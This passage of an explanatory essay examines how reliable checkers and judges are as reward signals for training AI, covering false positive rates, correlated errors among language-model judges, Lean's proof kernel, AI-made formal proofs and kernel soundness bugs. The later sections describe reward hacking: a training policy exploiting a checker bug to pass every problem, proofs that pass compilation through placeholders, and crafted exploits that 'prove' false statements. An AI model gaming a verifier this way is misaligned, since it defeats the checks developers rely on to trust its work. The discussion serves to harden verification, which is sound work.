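An oracle can meet both conditions and still be nearly useless if few outputs are good. Let p be the share of good outputs. By Bayes' rule,

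P(good | pass) = p · TPR / ( p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR )

Suppose that 1 percent of outputs are good and the oracle passes 95 percent of those. Out of a million outputs, 10,000 are good and 9,500 of them pass. With a false positive rate of 2 percent, 19,800 bad outputs also pass, so an output that passes has only a 32 percent chance of being good. With a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, only 99 bad outputs pass, and the chance is 99 percent. Rejecting good outputs lowers this chance far less. If the oracle with the lower false positive rate passed only half as many good outputs, the chance would still be 98 percent.

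The judge in the table, which passes 91.5 percent of good outputs and 7.5 percent of bad ones overall, would do much worse. An output it passed would have an 11 percent chance of being good. If all the good outputs were unusual and all the bad ones familiar, that chance would fall to 2 percent, barely more than the 1 percent that the developer started with.

Generating more candidates doesn't solve this. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that if a model keeps producing answers until a verifier accepts one, the accuracy of the accepted answers approaches the share of correct answers among those the verifier would accept. If the verifier's false positive rate is 2 percent, the developer in the example gets a correct answer about a third of the time, however many answers the model produces.

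A very low false positive rate is also hard to demonstrate by testing. If an oracle correctly rejects all n bad outputs in a test, the 95 percent upper bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n. A bound of 0.01 percent therefore requires about 30,000 bad outputs with no false passes, and those outputs must resemble the ones the oracle will face in use. Such a test is the main evidence available for a learned judge, but with a checker one can also examine the rule it applies and work out which wrong outputs could satisfy it.

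### Why checking can be easier than finding

A simple rule can be enough if each good output comes with evidence that is easy to check. Computer scientists call such evidence a certificate. For example, 13 × 17 is a certificate that 221 is not prime, because anyone can do the multiplication. The class NP consists of the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no algorithm that finds the answer in polynomial time, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

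*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of internet encryption, where confirming a solution takes a split second but finding one is practically impossible. It also gives the example of differential equations. Someone who guesses that y = e²ˣ solves y′ = 2y can confirm it by substitution. The result is the same whether the guess came from a textbook method or a hunch, so how typical the guess is doesn't affect the verdict.

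In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how long tasks take to do with how long they take to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but very little time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and it would take years to find out whether a diet of only bison and broccoli is good for people. Preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with a thorough set of tests, a computer can check a program in seconds.

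Wei proposes a "verifier's law" that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for verifiability: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many checks can run at once, the verdict tracks quality closely, and it gives a graded score. As support, he notes that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that these were easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, which weakens this evidence because it leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

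### Objections to the asymmetry

NP can't show that checking is easy in general, because by definition it contains only problems with easily checked certificates. Outside NP, checking can be harder than producing a solution. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. One remedy is to require the programmer to supply a proof that the program halts, and to have the checker reject any proof it can't verify. Checking is then easy again, but the checker also rejects good programs that come without such a proof.

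The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more practical objection. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he disagrees with the view, which he attributes to fellow alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that checking solutions is generally easy. Wentworth believes that most of the goods in his house have flaws he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for them when he bought the goods, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. He also can't write down a test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values. If he hires somebody to write part of an app, formally specifying what the code should do may take as much work as writing it. And if 100 workers each make one part of a product that fails, a worker may never learn whether his own part was to blame.

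Commenters on the essay replied that a buyer with little time can still benefit from goods that aren't the best. They also argued that choosing a refrigerator is less a hard computational problem than one nobody has stated precisely. The first reply is a fair defence of delegating work. In the second, they concede the point that matters most for a feedback oracle, because a certificate is useful only after somebody has stated what it must certify.

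Defenders of the asymmetry also say that a person who would never find a flaw can often confirm it once someone else points it out. An AI system could point out flaws for a person to confirm one by one, but this wouldn't show that there are no others.

### Checks that can refute but not confirm

A check is one-sided if its rejections are reliable but a pass means only that it found nothing wrong. TPTP's *Trusting the Verifier* calls a program that verifies theorem provers' output sound if every fault it reports is real, and complete if it finds every fault. A one-sided check is sound in this sense but incomplete.

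A checker that substitutes k = 1 into every equation in a proof about n² + n would catch the false equation in the induction proof. But it would pass a "proof" that works out the first thousand cases correctly and then concludes that the claim holds for every n.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how one-sided some common checks are. They had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, solve programming, logic and mathematics problems, and compared each check's verdicts with the true answers.

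| Problems | Check | Wrong outputs that the check caught | Passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | Public tests | 87.9% | 64.5% |
| CodeContests (programming) | Public tests | 91.3% | 20.7% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Format and other constraints | 34.8% | 73.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | The model's own search for errors | 12.5% | 46.3% |

The public tests and constraint checks never rejected a correct solution, because they test only requirements that every correct solution must meet. The model's own search for errors had no such guarantee, but 95.8 percent of its rejections were right. A pass is less reliable when correct programs are rare. The tests caught similar shares of wrong programs on the two programming benchmarks, TACO and CodeContests, but programs that passed were wrong three times as often on TACO. By Bayes' rule, these figures imply that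 about 6 percent of the model's programs were correct on TACO and about 25 percent on CodeContests.

Some checks err mainly by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99 percent of the answers accepted by rule-based mathematics checkers are right, but that these checkers accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accept 35 to 58 percent of correct answers. Similarly, a valid certificate confirms a claim, but a solver's failure to produce one doesn't refute it.

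### When the generator and the evaluator make the same mistakes

The judge in the four-cell example had an overall false positive rate of 7.5 percent because most of the wrong outputs it was given were unusual. On familiar wrong outputs, its rate was 30 percent. The predictability scores in *RealMath-Eval* suggest that a language model's mistakes tend to be familiar. If the evaluator is a language model with similar training, the generator will tend to make the mistakes that the evaluator is most likely to pass.

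Lu and colleagues looked for this pattern in 37 models on nine benchmarks with checkable answers. Each model solved problems, and models then verified their own solutions, solutions from other models in the same family, and solutions from other families. Verification across families improved accuracy the most, and the benefit was smaller when the solver's and verifier's answers were more alike. Better solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

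Shared errors may not be the only reason self-verification adds so little. Lu and colleagues found signs that Qwen3 models had already checked their work while solving in 96 percent of their solutions, compared with 1 to 2 percent for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A second check by the same model may therefore repeat the first. But such repetition wouldn't explain why more capable models accept more of their own family's mistakes.

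Adding more judges helps only if they make different errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Kohli computed the average correlation φ between two judges' errors and converted it into a number of effective votes:

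effective votes = k / ( 1 + (k − 1) · φ )

With k = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

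Judges might also make the same errors because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, which keeps the effect of difficulty but breaks any other link between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, so difficulty, measured this way, explains little of the original correlation. But the "right" answer here is a majority opinion, so a shared "error" on an ambiguous sentence may be a defensible reading.

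Evidence is mixed on whether judges that score answers against a rubric, a list of criteria, make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three language models on 84 cases that a different kind of judging model had gotten wrong with high confidence. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports much less agreement among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, whose errors overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research tasks and 20.6 percent on coding tasks. Even this overlap may be more than chance would produce. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, independent judges that were each wrong on 20 percent of items would overlap by 11 percent.

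A judge's error rate can also change as the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68 percent of a weak generator's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong one's. A developer who tested the verifier on the weak generator would have measured a false positive rate of 32 percent, but the rate would have been 83 percent after switching to the strong generator.

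### Where the prior gets back in

A checker with fixed rules doesn't share the generator's prior, but people and models decide what it checks and what it sees. One way the prior can enter is through the specification. Its author has to foresee what a correct output can look like, and the usual forms come to mind most easily, as with the programs that failed on a full stop. If a language model writes the specification, its own prior shapes the list of cases. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which language models wrote new tests to repair weak test suites for programs. The tests were defective 61.9 percent of the time and rejected a solution known to be correct. This doesn't prove that typicality caused the defects, but it does mean that running a program against tests is only as independent of the prior as the tests are.

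Independence also depends on the choice of tasks. Somebody has already solved most problems that have answer keys, and developers tend to train on these problems because the keys exist. Gupta and Joshi note that most tasks in the studies they reviewed were mathematical, and that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. A checker may grade unusual solutions to standard exercises correctly but never be applied to an unusual problem.

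The checker also can only check proofs that the policy produces. Suppose the policy produces a proof like the handshake proof once in 10,000 attempts. If a developer draws 16 samples for a problem, the chance that at least one is such a proof is about 0.16 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 samples.

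## How a proof checker reaches its verdict

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language and checks the proofs by fixed rules. In 1998, the mathematicians Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees studied the proof for four years and declared themselves 99 percent sure of it, according to Xataka. Because the referees couldn't settle whether the proof was right, Hales organised a project to rewrite it for a computer to check, which finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

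Lean, which Leo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013, is now mathematicians' favourite proof assistant. Its shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and a new proof can cite any of them.

### One small theorem

The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* uses a theorem that is almost too simple to need a proof. If p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. In Lean, it looks like this:

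```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line, up to the `:=`, is the formal statement. The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". The lines after `by` are the proof script, a list of commands called tactics. `intro h` assumes that p ∧ q is true and names the assumption h. `apply And.intro` splits the goal q ∧ p into two smaller goals, q and p. The last two lines prove q from the right half of h and p from the left half.

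Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as a value of that type, much as 7 is a value of the type "whole number". LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem to a function in a program. In its example, the function takes a proof of p ∧ q and returns a proof of q ∧ p.

A part of Lean called the elaborator turns the script into an explicit version of that function, the proof term:

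```
fun (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The elaborator is large, and users can extend it with their own tactics. It fills in details the author left out and may search for long stretches of the proof by itself. The much smaller kernel then checks the resulting term.

The kernel checks the term by working out the type of each piece. Since h is a proof of p ∧ q, `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p. The rule `And.intro` takes a proof of any statement a and a proof of any statement b, in that order, and returns a proof of a ∧ b. Here it receives proofs of q and p, so it returns a proof of q ∧ p. The whole term therefore has the type p ∧ q → q ∧ p, which matches the statement, and the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks larger proofs in the same way, though it often has to unfold definitions or do arithmetic before it can tell whether two types match.

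Now suppose the author mixes up the two halves and the term ends in `And.intro h.left h.right`. The rule needs a proof of q first but gets a proof of p. Since p and q can be any statements, no rule turns one into the other, and the kernel would reject the term, though the elaborator usually catches the mismatch first and reports an error. The wrong proof contains the same words as the right one, so a language model could easily assign it just as high a probability.

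The faulty induction proof about n² + n fails for the same reason. Its author has to prove that (k + 1)² + (k + 1) equals (k² + k) + 2k. The two sides differ by 2, so no tactic can prove them equal, including the one that normally proves such identities.

In Lean, an author who can't prove a step may write `sorry` in its place, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* demonstrates on the theorem that 2 equals 2. Lean then issues a warning and treats the missing step as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem, including the one `sorry` adds.

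Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three axioms, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reproduces output that lists them. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any collection that has one. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction. A mathematician used to set theory gives up little by accepting Lean's rules. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that showed how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some additional large infinities.

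### Why a small kernel is enough

If the axioms are true and every rule leads only from true statements to true ones, then whatever the kernel accepts is true, no matter how the proof was found. A bug in a tactic can waste time or produce a bad term, which the kernel will reject. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel, including code by language models, "untrusted search".

Nicolaas de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician, began the proof assistant Automath in the late 1960s, decades before Lean. Under de Bruijn's criterion, a proof assistant should produce proofs that a separate program can check, and this program should be small enough for a person to inspect. Robin Milner's LCF, from the 1970s, instead protects its theorems with a special data type. Only the functions that carry out the rules of logic can create a value of that type. Users can write any search program they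 like, but it can produce a theorem only by calling those functions.

Lean follows de Bruijn's approach. It stores the proof terms, which anyone can export to a checker that somebody else wrote. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) counts 36 such checkers in a public collection. Cross-checking matters because a kernel can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports one that was fixed in July 2026.

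Breitner wanted a checker that wouldn't depend on this kind of luck. In the summer of 2026, he tried one that justified each of its steps in set theory. Whenever it simplified an expression, for example, it also had to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. It got through a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use. He then created con-leche, which comes with a general proof that it never accepts a false statement, so it doesn't have to justify each step as it runs.

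### Why the style of a proof doesn't matter

The encyclopedia article gives two other proofs of the small theorem. One is the function itself, written directly in a single line without tactics. The other is just the word `grind`, a tactic that searches for a proof automatically. The three scripts look different, but each produces a term of the same type, and the kernel accepts all three. Layout and comments don't reach the kernel, whereas the programs in Xin's study could reject a correct answer because of a full stop.

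The handshake proof can pass in the same way. Mathlib already contains a theorem that, in any network of points and links, the numbers of links at each point add up to twice the total number of links. If the points are n + 1 people and the links are handshakes between every pair, each person has n handshakes, so n(n + 1) = 2 × (number of handshakes).

For terms, the kernel meets the typicality condition about as well as any oracle could. Given enough time and memory, it accepts any valid term for a statement, however improbable the term is. Familiarity can still affect how hard it is to produce a term. An argument in a well-covered area can cite Mathlib, while one in a new area may need thousands of lines of definitions first. Tactics also handle some kinds of reasoning better than others, so a failed script doesn't show that the idea behind it was wrong.

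Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* responds to the concern that having one computer check another's work is circular by pointing out that language models and proof checkers are very different kinds of software, the first statistical and the second completely literal. This difference also addresses the worry about shared errors well. Lu and colleagues' experiments suggest that a second language model may find the same false step plausible, but the kernel doesn't use plausibility to check a proof.

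### Training a model on the kernel's verdict

To use Lean as a feedback oracle, a developer starts with a collection of formal statements. The policy writes a proof of one of them, and Lean compiles it. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts a complete proof of that exact statement from the permitted axioms, and 0 otherwise. Some systems instead work one tactic at a time. Lean reports which goals remain after each tactic, and a search program tries several ways to continue.

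A policy learns nothing from a theorem that it never proves, since all its attempts get the same reward. Developers therefore need many statements, including some that the policy can prove.

The best-documented case is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in a *Nature* paper that Lean's news list dates to November 2025. DeepMind modelled it on AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A language model translated ordinary mathematics problems into millions of formal statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. Even a mistranslated problem could serve as an exercise, because the kernel checks the proof against the formal statement, not the original problem. Before solving each of the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on millions of variations of it.

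At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. A second DeepMind program solved the geometry problem, and together they scored enough for a silver medal. However, people had translated the problems into Lean, and the computation took days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

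Other companies soon had strong provers too. Lean's news list records that AxiomProver solved 8 of the 12 problems in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest, while it was under way. The list also records that people and AI systems working together proved and formalised answers to previously open problems posed by Paul Erdős, and that Lean plays a key role in Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) gave Aristotle and another prover, Aleph, the task of proving that cryptographic software met its mathematical specification. Klaus and colleagues could use the proofs without trusting either prover because the Lean kernel checked every proof.

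By the summer of 2026, general-purpose models were writing proofs that mathematicians had expected to take years. According to an account quoted on skybrian-links.exe.xyz, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI guided the company's model Sol to a complete formalisation of a counterexample to a conjecture by Erdős, which he announced on 26 June. Hales notes that OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, together with a formal proof, on 8 September.

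The largest of these projects was to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had led an effort to formalise one in Lean since 2024. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced that dozens of copies of its model Claude had formalised a proof in 11 days. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, using 29,500 intermediate theorems. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. They succeeded on a platform that kept a graph of the theorems still to prove, with only occasional instructions from Tianyi Peng, the researcher in charge. The proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparison tool confirmed that its statement of the theorem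 matches Mathlib's. Buzzard compiled the code himself. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he also said we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result, since the theorem was already known to be true.

Anthropic's account describes how the agents used Lean, not how Anthropic trained the model, so Fermat is better evidence of the kernel's contribution to search than of its contribution to training. One agent could build on another's theorem without rereading its proof, because Lean had already checked it. Even a small error rate would have undermined a chain of nearly 30,000 theorems. If each theorem had independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, about three would have been wrong on average, and the chance that all were right would have been about 5 percent.

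### The Riemann Hypothesis

Buzzard could compare the Fermat proof with one that mathematicians had trusted for decades, but no such proof existed for the Riemann Hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture is about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The conjecture is that the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If it is true, mathematicians have the tightest possible limit on their error when they estimate how many primes lie below a given number.

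On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released what he believed was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). He posted a four-page note that sketched the ideas in fragments, and an archive of Lean code with 175,187 files, about 17 million lines and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. He did not release a paper. He had drafted a prose version with Claude, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he chose not to publish it.

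The work had taken about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. In August, Anthropic had reported a smaller result that Claude reached while attempting the hypothesis. According to the note, the new argument is based on Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials with a zero repeated many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this. Claude imitated the repetition with a long chain of theta lifts, which carry information from one group of symmetries to another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain has about √X links. Alpöge had steered the work toward this approach. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

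Mathematicians had good reason to be suspicious, since claimed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis appear every year and, as Maier notes, almost all are wrong. Anthropic recounts that a prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year, 1908. A judge that passed just 1 percent of those would have accepted about six.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's release, Buzzard published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026), a guide to claims that a computer has checked a theorem. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code, and Buzzard wanted readers to know what they could conclude from that code. He set out four questions to answer before trusting it. On 21 November, the day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities answered yes to all four in a joint statement,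 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A proof of a misstated theorem is worthless, and the kernel can't detect whether a formal statement matches the informal one. Alpöge avoided much of this risk by using a definition that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis more than a year earlier, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* confirms that Mathlib's maintainers had checked the library's version. In that version, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. The negative even integers are the well-understood exceptions. The function has no natural value at s = 1, but Lean has to assign it one, so the definition excludes that point.

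For the code to compile, Lean has to process every file without errors, which can take a very powerful computer. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public record of the checks. According to Maier, it includes a second build in a sandbox, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, which again produced an identical export. The Mathlib files that Alpöge used were also identical to the official ones.

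**Does the code prove that statement?** Lean lets authors redefine familiar symbols, so a theorem can look like the Riemann Hypothesis and mean something else. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two tools compared it with the theorem that Alpöge's code proves, and both found an exact match. One of them, comparator, also checks the proof itself. Reservoir, a catalogue of Lean software, lists the conditions for comparator's guarantee, including a working sandbox and a correct kernel. If the user also turns on the independent checker nanoda, only one of the two kernels has to be correct. Developers use similar tools to score provers. Reservoir also lists SafeVerify, which can check the 2025 Olympiad solutions from ByteDance's Seed Prover against the original statements.

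Volunteers ran several checkers on the exported proof to see whether it was valid or exploited a flaw in Lean. The export is a file of definitions and proof terms with no executable code, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Maier reports the state of the checks on the morning of 22 November, and Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* adds running times from Sutherland's record.

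| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | Accepted every file; a run on the full export was unfinished |
| nanoda | Accepted the export in about 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Accepted the export in about 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Accepted the export |
| lean4lean | Accepted every file, five of them only with a higher limit on computation steps |

A checker can fail to accept a valid proof because it runs out of steps. This happened with the five files, which passed when Sutherland raised the limit and ran them again.

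The sources disagree on whether Lean's official kernel had accepted the export. The joint statement lists it among the checkers that had, but Maier reports a day later that this run hadn't reached a verdict. Comparator's own kernel checks on the main proof were also still running, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for them. The disagreement makes little difference to the overall evidence, because the official kernel had already accepted every file one by one and the other checkers had reported no errors. Con-leche and con-ron also each come with a formal proof that, assuming set theory, they can't accept a false statement.

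### What is established and what is still open

These checks establish that the Riemann Hypothesis, as Mathlib states it, follows from Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of anything being "fishy" was "approximately zero". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo independently repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Volunteers combined the proof with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the divisors of whole numbers that is true exactly when the hypothesis is. Comparator accepted the combined result in full.

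Alpöge made the announcement the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and his note denies that the timing was a publicity move. Readers don't have to trust him or Claude, because they can download the files and run a checker that he had no part in writing.

The release also covers less than some headlines suggested. Alpöge proved the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in arithmetic progressions. His theorems don't include the broader families of functions that mathematicians often mean by "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis", though he expects to extend the method to some of them.

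Mathematicians still have to work out a readable explanation of the proof, since even Alpöge hasn't mastered all of it. Rubinstein has drafted an explanation. Alpöge plans a proper write-up and expects the argument to become much shorter.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of its release, the institute couldn't have considered awarding the prize before November 2028.

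## What an accepted proof does not rule out

An accepted proof can mislead people in two ways. A bug in the checker can let an invalid proof through, or a valid proof can prove something other than what its readers think. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration in Lean, makes the same distinction, noting that people can trust a Lean-verified proof as far as they trust the kernel's code, but that Lean offers no guarantee against false statements that users or AI tools write into their files.

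A kernel has a soundness bug if it accepts a proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose the kernel has accepted both p and "not p". Then "p or q" follows from p, whatever q is, and because "not p" rules out p, q must be true.

In training, a soundness bug is worse than the ordinary errors of a learned judge. A learned judge might pass 2 percent of bad proofs and reject the rest, but a policy that found a soundness bug could use it on every problem, whether or not the statement was true, and each reward would make it more likely to do so again. The checker's false positive rate on that policy's outputs could go from almost zero to almost 100 percent within one training run. Developers can test for such a bug by mixing a few statements they know to be false into the training problems. If the kernel accepts a proof of any of them,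 something is broken.

### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, which he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug. According to de Moura's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix ready an hour later. Breitner reviewed it, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day. The conjecture is still open, because the same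 bug could have been used just as easily to prove it.

The proof exploited two unrelated bugs, each a missing check. Lean's kernel failed to check the types of some parameters in certain nested data types. Nanoda checked those parameters, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression. The proof put an expression that the old nanoda would accept into a parameter that Lean's kernel didn't check. An ordinary Lean file couldn't have triggered the kernel bug, because the elaborator makes the missing check before anything reaches the kernel. Kumar's file used Lean's programming features to bypass the elaborator.

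Hindustan Times gives the usual argument for cross-checking, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument when errors are accidental. If two checkers each went wrong on one proof in 10,000, independently, both would go wrong on the same proof only once in 100 million. But someone trying to fool both checkers needs only one proof that exploits a bug in each, and the bugs can be different.

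Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that both bugs came to light around the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a hostile essay on automated proof, blames the failure of both checkers on shared blind spots. According to De Moura, however, the checkers had different bugs, and a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. The explanation does fit another checker, lean4lean, which had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had carried over the kernel's handling of these data types.

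### More bugs, found with AI

Soundness bugs used to attract little attention outside the field. *Talk on Formal Verification* (Carneiro, 2016) quotes an exchange from that year in which Lawrence Paulson of Cambridge said he knew of no published machine proof of a theorem that had turned out to be false, although users had reported errors in various proof assistants.

AI systems have made the bugs much easier to find. In March 2026, a search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of False in Rocq, another widely used proof assistant. On 22 July, three days before Kumar's disproof appeared, Lean released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's release notes of 10 August list five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could also affect people who used the comparison tool comparator without an external checker.

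Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used the company's internal models to find three more ways to prove False. Lean 4.34, released on 14 September, fixed them.

| Fault | Other checkers |
|---|---|
| The result of comparing two expressions could depend on earlier comparisons | nanoda and another checker caught both known exploits |
| When the kernel couldn't classify an expression, it skipped a safeguard instead of rejecting the expression | nanoda accepted the bad proof too; lean4lean probably lacks the fault |
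| A memory counter could overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that supports running Lean programs | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The safeguard bug supports the essay's warning about shared blind spots better than the Collatz case does, because both the official kernel and nanoda accepted the same bad proof.

All three faults required deliberately constructed input. This weakens the essay's further claim that flaws are bound to slip through because machines now produce so many proofs, since even a million proofs written in good faith are unlikely to include one that exploits such a fault. The risk is greater when a policy in training makes a million attempts, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever passes, including an exploit the policy found by accident.

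Nobody can tell from the number of fixes how many bugs remain. Many fixes could mean that the kernel was in poor condition, or that people had examined it unusually closely.

### What each defence covers

Lean's guide to validating proofs puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. Nobody has looked at what the code does, so the user should take the same precautions as against an attacker, even if no harm is intended. The guide describes four levels of checking, each of which catches more than the one before.

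| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in tactics |
| List of axioms | Catches `sorry` and extra axioms anywhere in the results the theorem depends on |
| Replay of the stored proofs through the kernel | Catches theorems that code slipped into Lean's records without a check |
| comparator with an external checker | Catches altered statements, malicious code and bugs that only some of the checkers have |

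Some failures can be detected just by checking which axioms a proof depends on. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs from one model on one benchmark because they relied on a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean had compiled all 44, so a developer who rewarded every successful compilation would have rewarded the 19 incomplete proofs too.

The same list of axioms exposes a more elaborate trick in Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). Lean can run compiled code to settle a calculation and accept the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits, a security company, found a text-handling function whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. The company used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, with blue check marks beside them. The kernel had no bug,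 because it accepts the compiled code's answer without checking it. The list showed one axiom more than the usual three. Lean's developers fixed the last of the mismatch five days after the report.

Comparator builds the code in a sandbox, then examines only the exported proof, outside the sandbox. This protects against code that interferes with the checking. The bug Hulin found was harmless under this procedure because it required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel.

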